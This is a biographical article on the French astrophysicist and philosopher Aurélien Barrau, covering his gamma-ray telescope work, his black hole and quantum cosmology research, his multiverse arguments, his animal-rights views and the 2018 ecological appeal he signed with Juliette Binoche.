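# Aurélien Barrau: from Grenoble astrophysicist to ecological campaigner

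## How did Aurélien Barrau become a physicist and a philosopher?

Aurélien Barrau, born in Neuilly-sur-Seine in 1973, is a French astrophysicist and philosopher. He is a professor at Université Grenoble Alpes and works at the Laboratoire de physique subatomique et de cosmologie (LPSC), a particle physics and cosmology laboratory in Grenoble. Most of the French public first heard of him in September 2018, when he launched an appeal for political action on the ecological crisis. By then he had been doing physics research for more than twenty years.

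His own *Curriculum vitae* (2013) is the fullest account of the first eighteen of those years. University, laboratory and prize records confirm its main points, but he is the only source for its counts of lectures and teaching hours.

### The gamma-ray telescope at Thémis

Barrau did his doctoral research from 1995 to 1998 at the Laboratoire de physique nucléaire et de hautes énergies (LPNHE), on the Jussieu campus in Paris. The CNRS, France's national research organisation, runs the laboratory jointly with the Paris universities. His subject was CAT, the Cherenkov Array at Thémis, a very-high-energy gamma-ray telescope that began operating in autumn 1996 at a disused solar power station in the Pyrenees.

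Gamma rays of this kind never reach the ground. Each one strikes the upper atmosphere and sets off a shower of charged particles, which travel faster than light does in air and so give off a faint flash, called Cherenkov light, that lasts a few billionths of a second. A mirror on the ground collects the flash and forms an image of the shower on a camera. Cosmic rays, which are fast charged particles from space, also produce showers, far more often than gamma rays do. Their images are broader and more ragged than the narrow, regular images of gamma-ray showers, so a camera with finer pixels is better at telling them apart.

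CAT's designers therefore put their effort into the camera, which Barrau and his colleagues described in *The CAT Imaging Telescope for Very-High-Energy Gamma-Ray Astronomy* (1998). It had 546 fast phototubes spaced 0.12 degrees apart, with 54 larger ones in two rings around them. The telescope covered energies from 250 gigaelectronvolts to a few tens of teraelectronvolts. The lower limit is roughly a hundred billion times the energy of a photon of visible light. By then, the telescope had detected three sources, the Crab Nebula and the active galaxies Markarian 421 and Markarian 501.

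Barrau's thesis ranged from electronics to astrophysics. One part described the small phototubes and the fast readout, and their laboratory tests. Another set out an analysis method that used all the information in each shower image. CAT shared its site with a second, independent detector, and the two recorded the same gamma-ray events, the first time two instruments on one site had done so. This mattered because astronomers still had reason to question the technique's reliability.

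He was also lucky that the galaxy Markarian 501 flared in 1997. On average it outshone the Crab Nebula, the steady source against which gamma-ray astronomers measure others. Barrau (1997) reported the detection in *Detection of VHE Gamma-Rays from MRK 501 with the CAT Imaging Telescope* at that summer's International Cosmic Ray Conference in Durban. In his thesis, he compared CAT's data with those of other ground-based telescopes and favoured the explanation that electrons in the galaxy's jet emit light as they spiral in a magnetic field, and that the same electrons then collide with that light and boost it to gamma-ray energies.

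The flare was also useful in cosmology. The space between galaxies contains a thin background of infrared light, partly left over from when galaxies formed. It is hard to measure directly because dust in the solar system and the Milky Way glows at the same wavelengths. A gamma ray that meets an infrared photon on its way to Earth can turn into an electron and a positron, so it never arrives. A dense background would therefore have removed the most energetic gamma rays from Markarian 501. Because CAT detected them, Barrau could work with the Meudon observatory and the Institut d'astrophysique spatiale to set an upper limit on the background. He calls the result one of the best estimates then available. In the same years he helped design HESS, a larger array of gamma-ray telescopes later built in Namibia.

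### Grenoble from 1998

In 1998 Barrau moved to the Grenoble laboratory where he still works, now called LPSC. According to its activity report, the laboratory opened in 1967 as the Institut des sciences nucléaires and took its present name at the end of 2002, because its research had spread from nuclear physics to everything between elementary particles and the history of the universe. CNRS Le Journal's author note *Aurélien Barrau* describes it as a joint unit of the CNRS, Joseph Fourier University and the engineering institute Grenoble INP.

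He arrived as an experimentalist and remained one for years. He was the laboratory's scientific coordinator for AMS, a particle detector on the International Space Station, until 2011 or 2012 (his CV has both dates). He helped build a detector for CREAM, a balloon experiment that carried cosmic-ray instruments into the stratosphere. From 2008 he coordinated the laboratory's part in LSST, the survey telescope in Chile now named after Vera Rubin, and he led the international work to calibrate its camera, which has more than three billion pixels.

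Alongside this he started a new line of research at the laboratory on black holes, relativity and quantum gravity, and this theoretical work makes up most of his list of publications. Barrau explains that in a large experiment ten or twenty years usually pass between joining and publishing, and the papers carry several hundred names, while theoretical work could be published at once under a few names. By 2013 he counted about fifty such articles on which he was a main author.

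By 2013 he was also a professor at Joseph Fourier University, Grenoble's science and medical university, which merged with two others in 2016 to form Université Grenoble Alpes. The French press calls him an astrophysicist, but he is classed administratively as a particle physicist because his chair belongs to section 29 of the national council that oversees university careers, which covers the elementary constituents of matter.

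On 1 October 2009 he became a junior member of the Institut universitaire de France (IUF). The IUF relieves a small number of selected professors of part of their teaching so that they can do research while staying at their own universities. According to the university of Pau (UPPA), its stated aims are to encourage high-level university research and strengthen work across disciplines. Université Joseph Fourier's *Neuf enseignants-chercheurs de l'UJF nommés à l'Institut universitaire de France* (2012) gives that year's national intake as 150, including nine from Grenoble, the second-largest group in the country.

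His posts have changed little since. *Aurélien Barrau*, a contributor's note in the science review Inference with a 2024 copyright date, describes him as a professor of astrophysics at Université Grenoble Alpes and a researcher at LPSC. It also lists him as a member of the Comité national de la recherche scientifique, the body of scientists that assesses CNRS researchers and laboratories.

### Teaching

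Until the IUF relief took effect in 2010, Barrau taught about 200 hours a year, slightly above the 192 hours that French law sets for university lecturers. He taught modern physics to first-year students, and mathematics, electrodynamics, electronics and electrical engineering to third-year students. His master's courses covered particle physics, particle astrophysics, general relativity and cosmology, and he offered doctoral students a course on black hole physics. He also taught an introduction to physics for philosophy undergraduates at Université Pierre-Mendès-France, Grenoble's university for the social sciences and humanities. Outside Grenoble, he taught at the École normale supérieure in Paris and at the physics school of Les Houches in the Alps, where his subjects included Cherenkov detectors in 2000 and primordial black holes in 2005.

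He coordinated the university's master's programmes in physics and ran one of them himself, the second-year course in subatomic physics and astroparticles. It was a natural recruiting ground for research students. He had supervised some thirty internships by 2013, and five doctoral theses on which he was the sole supervisor, the last of them still in progress:

| Years | Student | Subject |
|---|---|---|
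| 2000–2003 | G. Boudoul | Primordial black holes, cosmic rays and the Cherenkov imager for AMS |
| 2003–2006 | J. Grain | Black holes and cosmology in extended theories of gravity |
| 2007–2010 | A. Gorecki | A calibration bench for the LSST camera |
| 2008–2011 | Thomas Cailleteau | Loop quantum cosmology |
| 2012–2015 | Linda Linsefors | Observable consequences of quantum cosmology |

Boudoul and Julien Grain both went on to permanent research posts at the CNRS. Grain also became Barrau's most regular co-author, and in 2011 the two published a textbook, *Relativité générale*, with the scientific publisher Dunod. It is for students from the last year of a first degree upwards, including those at engineering schools. General relativity has a reputation for difficulty, largely because students must usually learn the geometry of curved spaces before reaching any physics. *Relativité générale*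 cuts down that formalism to reach cosmology and black holes quickly. It is 211 pages long, with worked exercises after each chapter.

In his CV, Barrau describes teaching as a privilege and a fair return to society. Academics often say this in CVs, but Barrau also volunteered to teach electrical engineering and an introductory course for philosophers, which few physicists with a growing research record do.

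### A second training

Barrau took his philosophy degrees when he was already a working physicist. By 2013 he held the full French sequence up to master's level, a *licence*, a *maîtrise* and a second-year master's, with the top grade of *très bien*. He named Jacques Derrida, Jean-Luc Nancy, Gilles Deleuze and Hélène Cixous as the writers who interested him. All four belong to the literary and speculative side of recent French thought, whereas physicists more often turn to analytic philosophy of science.

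His CV lists the degrees under "other interests", alongside music and the visual arts, but his publications suggest a more serious interest in philosophy. *Catastrophe : signe ou concept pour la physique contemporaine ?* (Barrau, 2009) discusses what the word "catastrophe" could mean in physics. It appeared in an issue of the philosophy review *Le Portique* on the idea of catastrophe. Of the six books he had written or co-written by 2013, three had philosophers as co-authors: Daniel Parrochia on the form and origin of the universe, Max Kistler on the multiverse, and Nancy.

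*Dans quels mondes vivons-nous?* (Barrau and Nancy, 2011) is the most purely philosophical of these books. Galilée published the 152-page work in its series *La Philosophie en effet*, and Fordham University Press published an English translation, *What's These Worlds Coming To?*, in 2014. Nancy, who died in 2021, taught at Strasbourg and wrote on community, the body and the sense of the world, in a style close to that of his friend Derrida.

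The plural in the title is central to the argument. Western thought has mostly assumed that there is one world with one order, and Barrau and Nancy ask what happens to thinking without that assumption. Barrau draws partly on physics, where some theories imply many universes. Nancy contributes the notion of "struction", from the Latin verb for piling up. Construction follows a plan and deconstruction takes a plan apart, while struction is what remains when things lie together in a heap, touching but not arranged by any principle. He thinks this describes the present world. The physics serves more as an invitation to take plurality seriously than as proof of the philosophy, since a multiverse, if there is one, would still obey laws, and Nancy's heap has none.

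Barrau later earned a doctorate in philosophy from Université Paris-Sorbonne, according to Inference. His 2013 CV stops at the master's degree, so the doctorate must have come after it. He probably earned it between 2013 and 2017, because Paris-Sorbonne merged into Sorbonne Université at the start of 2018. He was then in his early forties and held a full-time chair in physics.

*De la vérité dans les sciences* (Barrau, 2016), a short book on scientific truth, also dates from those years. It grew out of a public conversation with Anne Eyssidieux-Vaissermann, a philosophy teacher at a Grenoble lycée, held in the nearby spa town of Uriage at the invitation of the Société alpine de philosophie. ENIGMASS, a physics research cluster on whose steering committee Barrau had sat, funded the writing.

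### Lectures, radio and video before 2018

Barrau began speaking to the public as a doctoral student, explaining the science at the Thémis site to visitors. In 1999 he joined La main à la pâte, a network that brings experiments into primary schools. In 2003 he was scientific adviser for *Le Ciel ce soir*, a daily TV5 programme on the night sky. He also appeared in films on Arte and on the radio stations France Culture and France Inter. By 2013 he counted about forty invited public lectures over the preceding years, including talks for the world years of physics and astronomy.

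Barrau then widened both his subjects and his means of reaching people. García Landa's *A Bibliography of Literary Theory, Criticism and Philology* lists Barrau's lecture at Toulouse in October 2014 on Giordano Bruno, the sixteenth-century philosopher who argued for an infinity of worlds, and the first video of his eleven-part series on the universe, posted on YouTube in July 2017. In March 2017, CNRS News' *Aurélien Barrau* listed his article for general readers on whether anyone can test for parallel universes.

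In *Deux visions complémentaires relatives à une « science poétique »*, the Belgian mathematician Jacques Bair compares this style with that of Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who is also a celebrity scientist in France. Bair finds that both men try, in different ways, to combine scientific rigour with an aesthetic and even metaphysical sensibility.

### Honours

Barrau's earliest major award was the Bogoliubov Prize, for young theoretical physicists whose results are already recognised worldwide. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international centre in Dubna, Russia, founded the prize in 1999. JINR's *N.N. Bogoliubov Prize for Young Scientists* announces the award to Barrau for a series of papers on astrophysics and cosmology, and singles out his studies of quantum physics near black holes. Some accounts date the prize to 2005, but the notice gives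 2006, with a presentation by the institute's director on 15 December during a visit by a CNRS delegation. The surviving copy is on Barrau's own laboratory pages and is marked as slightly modified, but it is still the closest thing to a first-hand record.

Joseph Fourier University gave Barrau its medal in 2010. He was then invited to two of the best-known centres for theoretical research, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in February 2011 and the Institut des hautes études scientifiques near Paris in June 2013.

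In 2012 Barrau won the Thibaud Prize, which the Académie des Sciences, Belles-Lettres et Arts de Lyon awards every two years from a bequest by the nuclear physicist Jean Thibaud. The academy's *Prix Thibaud 2022*, which gives the rules for a recent round, requires candidates to be between 30 and 40, to work in a French laboratory, and to have distinguished themselves in theoretical or experimental nuclear, particle or astroparticle physics. Barrau was 39 when he won. The academy normally picks two winners, but the *Liste des lauréats du prix Thibaud de 1963 à 2018* shows three for 2012, Barrau, Sandrine Laplace and Jacques Marteau. Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond, who shared the prize in 1969, also went on from theoretical physics to write about the place of science in society.

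## What did he work on in cosmology, black holes and quantum gravity?

Barrau began with detectors, and after moving into theory he still focused on what they might pick up. He would assume that an unproven idea about black holes or the start of the universe was true, then calculate what should reach the Earth as a result. Physicists call this phenomenology. Those working on quantum gravity, who try to join quantum mechanics to Einstein's theory of gravity, badly need it because they have many theories and almost no data. No observation has yet confirmed any of the ideas Barrau worked out this way.

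### Instruments

After his thesis work on CAT, a gamma-ray telescope, Barrau coordinated the Grenoble group on AMS, an orbiting detector that measures charged particles before they reach the atmosphere. Its magnet bends their paths, and an antimatter particle curves the opposite way from its ordinary counterpart. The curve gives the particle's momentum, and a Cherenkov imager gives its speed, from the angle at which the particle emits light in a thin layer of material. Speed and momentum together determine the mass, so AMS can identify an antiproton, which has a proton's mass and the opposite charge.

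Barrau led the calibration of the LSST camera. Its pixels each respond slightly differently to light, and each pixel's response varies with colour. Astronomers estimate the distances of very faint galaxies from their colours, so an uncorrected flaw in the sensors would cause errors in the map of the universe. To prevent this, the calibration team shines light of known strength and colour on the sensors and records their output.

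### Antiprotons from small black holes

In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should slowly lose mass by giving off particles. In the usual picture, pairs of particles form near the edge of the hole, one falls in, and the other escapes with energy that comes from the hole's mass. Smaller holes are hotter. A hole as heavy as the Sun would be less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, far too cold for its radiation to be measured. A hole of ten million tonnes would give off particles with a typical energy of about a gigaelectronvolt, roughly what it takes to make a proton.

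As a black hole radiates, it shrinks, grows hotter and radiates faster. Its lifetime is proportional to the cube of its mass. One that began with 500 million tonnes in a space the size of a proton would be reaching its end now. Dying stars leave much heavier black holes, so only the dense early universe could have made one this light. Physicists therefore call such black holes primordial. In *Antimatter from primordial black holes*, Barrau gave two reasons to look for them: a detection would check Hawking's calculation and reveal the early universe on scales too small for other observations.

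In *Antiprotons from primordial black holes* (2002), Barrau, Boudoul and colleagues calculated how many antiprotons primordial black holes would produce, using a program that particle physicists use to simulate collisions. A hot enough black hole emits quarks and gluons, which cannot exist alone and immediately turn into jets of ordinary particles, including a few antiprotons. Nearly all the antiprotons would come from black holes with masses between one million and 100 million tonnes.

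Antiprotons suit the purpose because they are scarce and physicists understand their ordinary source. Cosmic rays contain fewer than one antiproton for every ten thousand protons, and they produce antiprotons by striking the gas between the stars. Barrau and his colleagues calculated this background and compared it with data from the AMS, BESS and CAPRICE experiments. The background alone matched the data. They then added black holes to the model until the total disagreed with the measurements at the 99% level.

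The limit on black holes depends on the thickness of the magnetic halo around the Galaxy, which traps antiprotons. A thicker halo encloses more black holes, so it would give more antiprotons for the same density of black holes near the Sun. Nobody knew the halo's thickness to better than a factor of fifteen. The team assumed the thinnest halo, which gives the weakest and so the most cautious limit, 5.3 × 10⁻³³ grams of black hole per cubic centimetre. Dark matter near the Sun has a density of about 5.3 × 10⁻²⁵ grams per cubic centimetre, so these black holes make up at most one part in a hundred million of it. Gamma rays from the whole sky give a similar limit.

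This is an upper limit rather than a detection, and it holds only if black holes evaporate as Hawking calculated. Some physicists had argued that quarks and gluons would be so dense around a hot hole that they would collide and lose energy before forming antiprotons. Barrau and his colleagues doubted this but calculated its effect. For a halo of medium thickness, the limit became 1.2 × 10⁻³², more than twice their cautious figure and therefore weaker. *Quantum Tunneling of Primordial Black Holes to White Holes* (Ewasiuk and Profumo, 2026) discusses a newer reason for doubt, a proposed effect called memory burden. The information stored in a hole would resist the hole's decay, and evaporation would stall after about half the mass had gone. A hole that started at 500 million tonnes would stop at 250 million, too cold to make many antiprotons, and the limit would become much weaker.

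The antiproton method is also limited to black holes close to the end of their lives, so the 2022 review *Primordial black hole constraints with Hawking radiation* gives no exclusion plot for it. Barrau's team had already suggested antideuterons, made of an antiproton and an antineutron, as a further test. Ordinary collisions produce very few of them, so detecting even a handful would be interesting. Physicists are still pursuing the idea, and *Antinuclei from Primordial Black Holes* (2025) cites the 2002 work.

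### A bounce in place of the Big Bang

If one runs the expansion of the universe backwards in general relativity, the density becomes infinite after a finite time and the equations stop working. Loop quantum gravity is one attempt at a better theory. In it, space is not continuous, and no surface can have an area smaller than about 10⁻⁶⁵ square centimetres. Physicists cannot yet solve the full theory for a universe, so in loop quantum cosmology they apply its main ideas to a very simple one, usually the same everywhere and in every direction.

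It changes one equation. Ordinary cosmology makes the square of the expansion rate, H, proportional to the density, ρ. Loop quantum cosmology adds a factor in brackets:

H² = (8πG/3) ρ (1 − ρ/ρc)

Here G is Newton's constant and ρc is a critical density of about 2 × 10⁹³ grams per cubic centimetre. At any density physicists have measured, the bracket is practically 1 and the equation is the old one. In a contracting universe the density climbs. When it reaches ρc, the bracket is zero, so H is zero too, and the contraction turns into expansion, an event called the Big Bounce. It happens because curvature in this theory is measured around small loops, and no loop can enclose less than the smallest area, so curvature cannot grow without limit. Physicists still use the equation. *Non-singular cosmologies matching regular black holes* (2025) takes it as the starting point for a black hole with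 no singularity.

Any trace of a bounce would probably be in the cosmic microwave background, the faint glow left from the hot early universe. Its slightly warmer and cooler patches grew from tiny quantum ripples. If there was a bounce, the ripples passed through it, and some of the longest could have come out stronger or weaker than the standard theory predicts. Whether anyone could see this today depends on the amount of inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion that most cosmologists place near the beginning. They measure it in e-folds, each stretching space by a factor of about 2.7, and observations require at least 65. The altered ripples could still fit inside the visible universe if there were not many more e-folds than that, but a longer inflation would have stretched them far beyond it.

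In *Duration of inflation and conditions at the bounce*, Linsefors and Barrau (2013) calculated how long inflation should last. They modelled a universe filled with a single field and supposed that, long before the bounce, the field was swinging like a pendulum. The swings grow as the universe contracts. Only the phase, the point the field has reached in its swing at a given moment, is random. They treated every phase as equally likely and followed the equations through the bounce. In most cases the bounce pushes the field far from its resting point, and it rolls back slowly, which drives inflation. The resulting probability distribution for the length of inflation peaks sharply at 145 e-folds, and values below 110 or above 170 are very unlikely.

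Linsefors and Barrau called inflation a clear prediction of the theory, reached without fine-tuning. But inflation can exceed 65 e-folds without a bounce, so agreement with the data is weak evidence for one. The 80 extra e-folds also make any trace of the bounce harder to detect, because they stretch everything by a further factor of more than 10³⁴.

It is harder to decide when to assign the probabilities. Earlier researchers had spread them evenly at the bounce, and Linsefors and Barrau grant that such a choice can change the answer a great deal. They argue that initial conditions should be set at the beginning, which in their model comes before the bounce. They add that an even spread over the phases of the field's oscillation stays even, while any other spread would change with time. These are good reasons for their choice if a single field and the simplified equations describe the contraction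 correctly.

A contracting universe probably doesn't shrink at exactly the same rate in every direction, and any difference grows on the way to the bounce. Linsefors and Barrau (2014), in *Exhaustive investigation of the duration of inflation*, included this unevenness in the model and found that the greater it is, the shorter the inflation. For some values, the most likely duration is only slightly above the minimum allowed by observations. Traces of the bounce might then survive for observers to detect, but 145 is no longer a general prediction.

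No observation has confirmed a bounce. The standard criticism of loop quantum cosmology is that nobody has derived it from the full theory of loop quantum gravity. Linsefors and Barrau accept this, saying only that their equations are "believed to capture the main quantum effects". In *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014), Barrau mentions a more basic doubt about whether quantum mechanics applies to the universe as a whole, which he credits to the cosmologist George Ellis.

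### Planck stars

The pressure that makes a contracting universe expand again might also act inside a black hole. In January 2014 Carlo Rovelli, one of the founders of loop quantum gravity, and Francesca Vidotto proposed that matter falling into a black hole stops short of infinite density, forms an extremely dense core, which they named a Planck star, and then rebounds. Inside the hole, the rebound is almost instantaneous. But gravity slows time there so much that to an outside observer the rebound takes billions of years, during which the object looks like an ordinary black hole.

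In April 2014, Barrau and Rovelli worked out in *Planck star phenomenology* what a black hole's final explosion would look like. In their model, a hole's lifetime still grew as the cube of its mass, as in Hawking evaporation, but the hole exploded when it had shrunk to about 70% of its original mass. Holes that explode today would have started with a mass of 6.1 × 10¹⁴ grams. Each would give off gamma rays of some tens of megaelectronvolts, and a one-square-metre detector would catch ten of these photons from about 200 light-years away. On one guess about the number of holes, there would be one explosion a day within that range. Barrau and Rovelli noted that some of the shortest known gamma-ray bursts would fit, but said nothing could be concluded from this.

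In July Rovelli and Hal Haggard argued for a shorter lifetime, in which a black hole could tunnel much sooner into a white hole, the time-reversed object that matter can only leave. The waiting time is about 0.2 times the square of the mass in Planck units, where the unit of mass is 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms and the unit of time is 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. A black hole whose waiting time equals the age of the universe, 8 × 10⁶⁰ time units, would therefore have a mass of about 6 × 10³⁰ units, or a little over 10²³ kilograms. In *Fast Radio Bursts and White Hole Signals*, Barrau, Rovelli and Vidotto (2014) put the figure at 1.2 × 10²³ kilograms, more than the mass of the Moon, in a ball 0.2 millimetres in radius.

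| Mass of the hole | Time to evaporate (grows as the cube) | Time to bounce (grows as the square) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10¹¹ kg | About the age of the universe | A few millionths of a second |
| 1.2 × 10²³ kg | More than 10³⁴ times the age of the universe | About the age of the universe |

If the square law is right, the low-mass black holes in the antiproton study would have disappeared almost as soon as they formed, so searching for their antiprotons today would be pointless.

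Barrau, Rovelli and Vidotto predicted two signals from the heavier holes. One is infrared, with a wavelength about equal to the size of the hole, 0.02 centimetres or somewhat more. The other consists of gamma rays of about a teraelectronvolt. The universe was hot enough when these holes formed for light to have that energy, and the light that fell in comes out with the same energy because so little time passes inside the hole. Telescopes of CAT's type detect such gamma rays, but they watch only a small patch of sky at a time and would easily miss a brief flash.

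By then astronomers had recorded a few fast radio bursts, millisecond flashes of radio waves that probably came from outside the Galaxy and had no known cause. Barrau, Rovelli and Vidotto suggested that exploding black holes produced them. The bursts had a wavelength of 20 centimetres, a thousand times longer than predicted, but the three physicists hoped that rotation and other neglected effects would explain the difference. Their idea could be tested because it implied that the observed wavelength should hardly change with distance. More distant black holes would have exploded earlier, when they were younger and lighter, and so emitted a shorter wavelength, which would almost cancel the stretching of the light by cosmic expansion.

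*A status report on the phenomenology of black holes* (2018) offers a way to close the gap. Tunnelling is random, like radioactive decay, so the calculated lifetime is only an average. A hole a thousand times heavier would emit at about the right wavelength. Its average lifetime would be a million times the age of the universe, but roughly one such hole in a million would have exploded by now. The report also notes that there is no detailed model of what a white hole emits.

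Later observations of fast radio bursts are strong evidence against the idea. Ewasiuk and Profumo point out that many sources flash repeatedly, while a black hole can explode only once. The bursts also seem to follow the formation of stars, while primordial black holes should be spread out like dark matter. And the signal from an exploding 10²³-kilogram hole should last less than a trillionth of a second unless something along its path stretches it. They conclude that white holes cause at most about a tenth of the bursts. They also calculate that holes would explode often enough to explain the bursts only if their masses and lifetimes were finely tuned. The repeating sources are better evidence because that argument does not depend on how many holes exist or how long they last.

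*Probing quantum gravity using high-energy astrophysics* (2019) identifies a problem with the gamma-ray signal by comparing the expected emission with the gamma-ray background of the whole sky. If primordial black holes made up most of the dark matter, each explosion would have to emit too little gamma-ray energy to count as a gamma-ray burst. Stronger explosions would fit the background only if the black holes were so rare that we would almost never see one explode.

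All these predictions rest on the square law, which nobody has derived from first principles. In most quantum tunnelling, the chance of crossing a barrier falls exponentially as the barrier grows. Ewasiuk and Profumo expect the exponent for a black hole to grow with its entropy, and so with the square of its mass in Planck units. For a hole of 10²³ kilograms, that square has more than sixty digits. Unless something makes the exponent much smaller, such a hole would take longer to explode than to evaporate, so it would never explode. Simplified calculations in loop quantum gravity do give the square law, so the matter is open. *Planck stars* (2017) calls the explosions a "speculative but realistic possibility" for observing quantum gravity, but they are no longer a realistic explanation for most fast radio bursts.

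### Can anyone test a multiverse?

Barrau has argued since at least 2007 that physicists can test theories with many universes. In *Physics in the multiverse* (2007), he presents the multiverse as a consequence of other theories, such as inflation combined with string theory, rather than as a theory in itself. He argues that if those theories pass tests in our universe, physicists can accept their other consequences too, just as they already trust general relativity inside black holes, where nobody can check it. He also makes a statistical argument that our universe, though a sample of one, can count against a theory that makes universes like ours very rare, once physicists allow for the fact that observers exist only where conditions permit them.

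He later applied the same reasoning to Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some world. Suppose a theory makes universe X nine times as likely as universe Y, but Y holds a hundred times as many observers. If only one universe exists, we should expect to be in X, but if both exist, we are probably in Y, where most observers are. Observing which universe we are in could therefore, in principle, help distinguish many-worlds from a single-world interpretation. An early calculation by the physicist Don Page strongly favoured many-worlds, but Barrau warns against taking it too seriously because its assumptions are so controversial.

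The obvious objection is that physicists have no agreed way to compare numbers of observers across universes, and different methods give different answers. Barrau admitted "severe technical shortcomings" here in 2007, yet in 2014 he described the problems as mostly technical and solvable in principle. That is optimistic, since the theory makes no testable prediction without a rule for counting observers. *Are there really many worlds in the "Many-worlds interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics?* (2020) raises another difficulty, that cosmology's universes and Everett's worlds come from different fields and are very hard to connect. The comparison with black holes also makes the multiverse seem better supported than it is, because general relativity has passed many tests, while string theory and the inflation that would produce endless universes have nothing like that record.

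Barrau also thinks that physicists give too much weight to Karl Popper's rule that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. He says that no single experiment has ever refuted a serious theory, and that scientists change the rules of science as they go. He may be right about the history, but the numbers would still be missing under a looser definition of science.

### Gravitational waves in a cavity

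In his most recent physics research, Barrau again examines what instruments could detect. In *Prospects for detection of ultra high frequency gravitational waves*, Barrau, García-Bellido and colleagues (2023) consider ripples in space at frequencies far above those that today's large detectors cover. Co-author Martineau (2023) explains the reason for looking there in the talk *New findings on (ultra) high-frequency gravitational waves*. No known object should produce a substantial signal above a few kilohertz, so a detection would point to something new. Pairs of very light primordial black holes are one candidate, because they would circle each other extremely fast before merging.

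The instrument is a metal cavity inside a strong magnet. A passing gravitational wave should turn a tiny part of the magnetic field's energy into microwaves of the same frequency, which build up in the cavity if it is tuned to that frequency. Others, including Blas and four co-authors in *Cavity Multimodes as an Array for High-Frequency Gravitational Waves* (2026), are working on the same technique. A detection is unlikely soon. Ewasiuk and Profumo judge that even planned cavities are orders of magnitude less sensitive than they would need to be to detect the expected mergers.

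The *European Physical Journal C* published the article by Barrau and colleagues on 20 March 2025, and it appears to be his latest in a physics journal. They had posted the first version two years earlier, so the publication date is weak evidence of new research after that version.

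## How did he become an ecological campaigner?

Barrau became a national campaigner over about three weeks in September 2018. His concern for animals began at least fifteen years earlier, and much of his later reasoning about ecology comes from it.

### Politics and animals

In his 2013 CV, Barrau lists two pieces with political titles for general readers. He wrote "La cosmologie, science rebelle" (cosmology, a rebel science) for the left-wing monthly *Le Monde diplomatique* in 2012. A year later, the online magazine Ragemag interviewed him for "L'astrophysique et la gauche" (astrophysics and the left). He also wrote about the age of the universe for *L'Humanité*, a daily with historic ties to the French Communist Party. These pieces suggest that he was on the left and did not hide it. But neither political title mentions ecology, so they are weak evidence that he would become an ecological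 campaigner.

His writing about animals is better evidence. In 2018 he published a book on animal rights with Louis Schweitzer, a former head of the carmaker Renault who had become president of a French animal-rights foundation in 2012. In the preamble to the second edition, *L'animal est-il un homme comme les autres ?*, Barrau and Schweitzer (2021) state that Barrau has been a vegetarian for more than twenty years, so he must have stopped eating meat by about 2001, soon after he moved to Grenoble. They add that the treatment of animals shaped many of his intellectual and professional choices, and that his interest in philosophy began with Jacques Derrida's writing on the subject. The claim about his career deserves some caution, because people often find early roots for their causes once they are famous for them, but his two decades as a vegetarian are harder to attribute to hindsight.

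Barrau sets out his moral argument in a passage that the publisher Dunod uses to present the book. He says we now know that many animals feel physical and mental pain. In his view, science can tell us what they feel but not what to do about it, so people have to decide whether they want to continue inflicting that pain. He insists that nothing obliges them to stop.

Barrau and Schweitzer do want them to stop, and both are convinced that animals should have rights. They present this as the next step in a long legal development. France first banned cruelty to animals in public in 1850, and since 1976 the law has also punished ill-treatment in private. In 2015 the Civil Code stopped classing animals as movable property and recognised them as living beings capable of feeling. In the book, they then ask which animals should have rights and how far those rights should go, including whether they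 would rule out eating meat and fish or using animals in medical research.

Barrau concedes that someone who knows that animals suffer, and does not mind, can accept every fact in this argument and still eat meat. The argument has force only for people who do mind and have so far avoided the choice.

He later added that each animal's life matters, a view that separates him from much of the conservation movement. In *Pourquoi ne fait-on rien ?*, a talk in Lyon, Barrau (2022) asked whether the trillion animals that people kill each year would count for nothing if as many births replaced them. Conservationists mostly count species and populations, and by that measure the births would make up for the deaths. In Barrau's view, even a perfectly sustainable slaughterhouse would be wrong.

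Dunod's description of the first edition takes its examples from 2017, so Barrau had probably finished the book before the appeal. In 2018, the art school in Annecy also published *Sur son visage sombre*, an interview with him that covers animal welfare, ecology and vegetarianism, according to the French art-book distributor Les presses du réel.

### The appeal of 3 September 2018

At the end of August 2018, Nicolas Hulot, a long-time environmentalist and Emmanuel Macron's environment minister, resigned live on air. According to The Independent's *'Global cataclysm'*, he called his time in office an "accumulation of disappointments" and no longer wanted to give the impression that the government was doing enough. He also complained of having felt "all alone" on environmental questions, as HuffPost reported too.

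Barrau and the actress Juliette Binoche responded within days with a tribune (an open letter or signed opinion piece), which *Le Monde* published on 3 September. Some biographies date the tribune to 2019, perhaps because Barrau's book of the same title came out that year.

In *Le plus grand défi de l'histoire de l'humanité*, a text of fewer than 250 words, Binoche and Barrau (2018) start from Hulot's resignation and call on those in power to act firmly and at once. They describe a planetary cataclysm of global warming, shrinking habitats, collapsing biodiversity, polluted soil, water and air, and rapid deforestation. They warn that at the current rate, almost nothing will be left in a few decades. They say the collapse has begun and the sixth mass extinction is moving at unprecedented speed, but there is still time to avoid the worst.

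Binoche and Barrau argue that a political programme is no longer credible unless it makes the fight against this cataclysm its concrete and declared priority, and that nobody can take a government seriously unless its first aim is to save what it still can. They ask politicians to make decisions independently of lobbies and to accept measures that may be unpopular. They conclude that many other causes are legitimate, but that if this one is lost, nobody will be able to fight for the rest.

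The appeal names none of the unpopular measures. It contains no emissions target, no date, no law to pass or repeal, and no view on who should pay. It does not mention Macron or any party, or what a government should do when saving habitats conflicts with jobs or housing. This vagueness probably helped to gather signatures, since a carbon tax or a limit on flying would have divided people who agreed that the matter was urgent. It also made it easy for a government to welcome the appeal without changing anything.

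Some of the appeal's factual claims are better supported than others. The Independent set the appeal beside a warning that scientists had published in *Nature* the year before, that mammals, birds and amphibians were dying out at rates comparable to those of the five earlier mass extinctions. That warning supports the appeal's sentence about extinction, but not its far stronger prediction that almost nothing will remain within decades. In Lyon four years later, Barrau corrected a similar claim of his own. He said that he often called the decline of life a fact, but that this was false if one counted bacteria, which were doing rather well.

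About 200 people signed the appeal. Most were actors, film directors, singers and writers, among them Alain Delon, Catherine Deneuve, Patti Smith, Bradley Cooper and Wim Wenders. Only 21 were natural scientists or mathematicians, and 12 of those were physicists or astrophysicists like Barrau. Eight, about 4% of all signatories, were specialists in the climate, the oceans or living species. They included the climatologist Jean Jouzel and the ecologist Sandra Lavorel.

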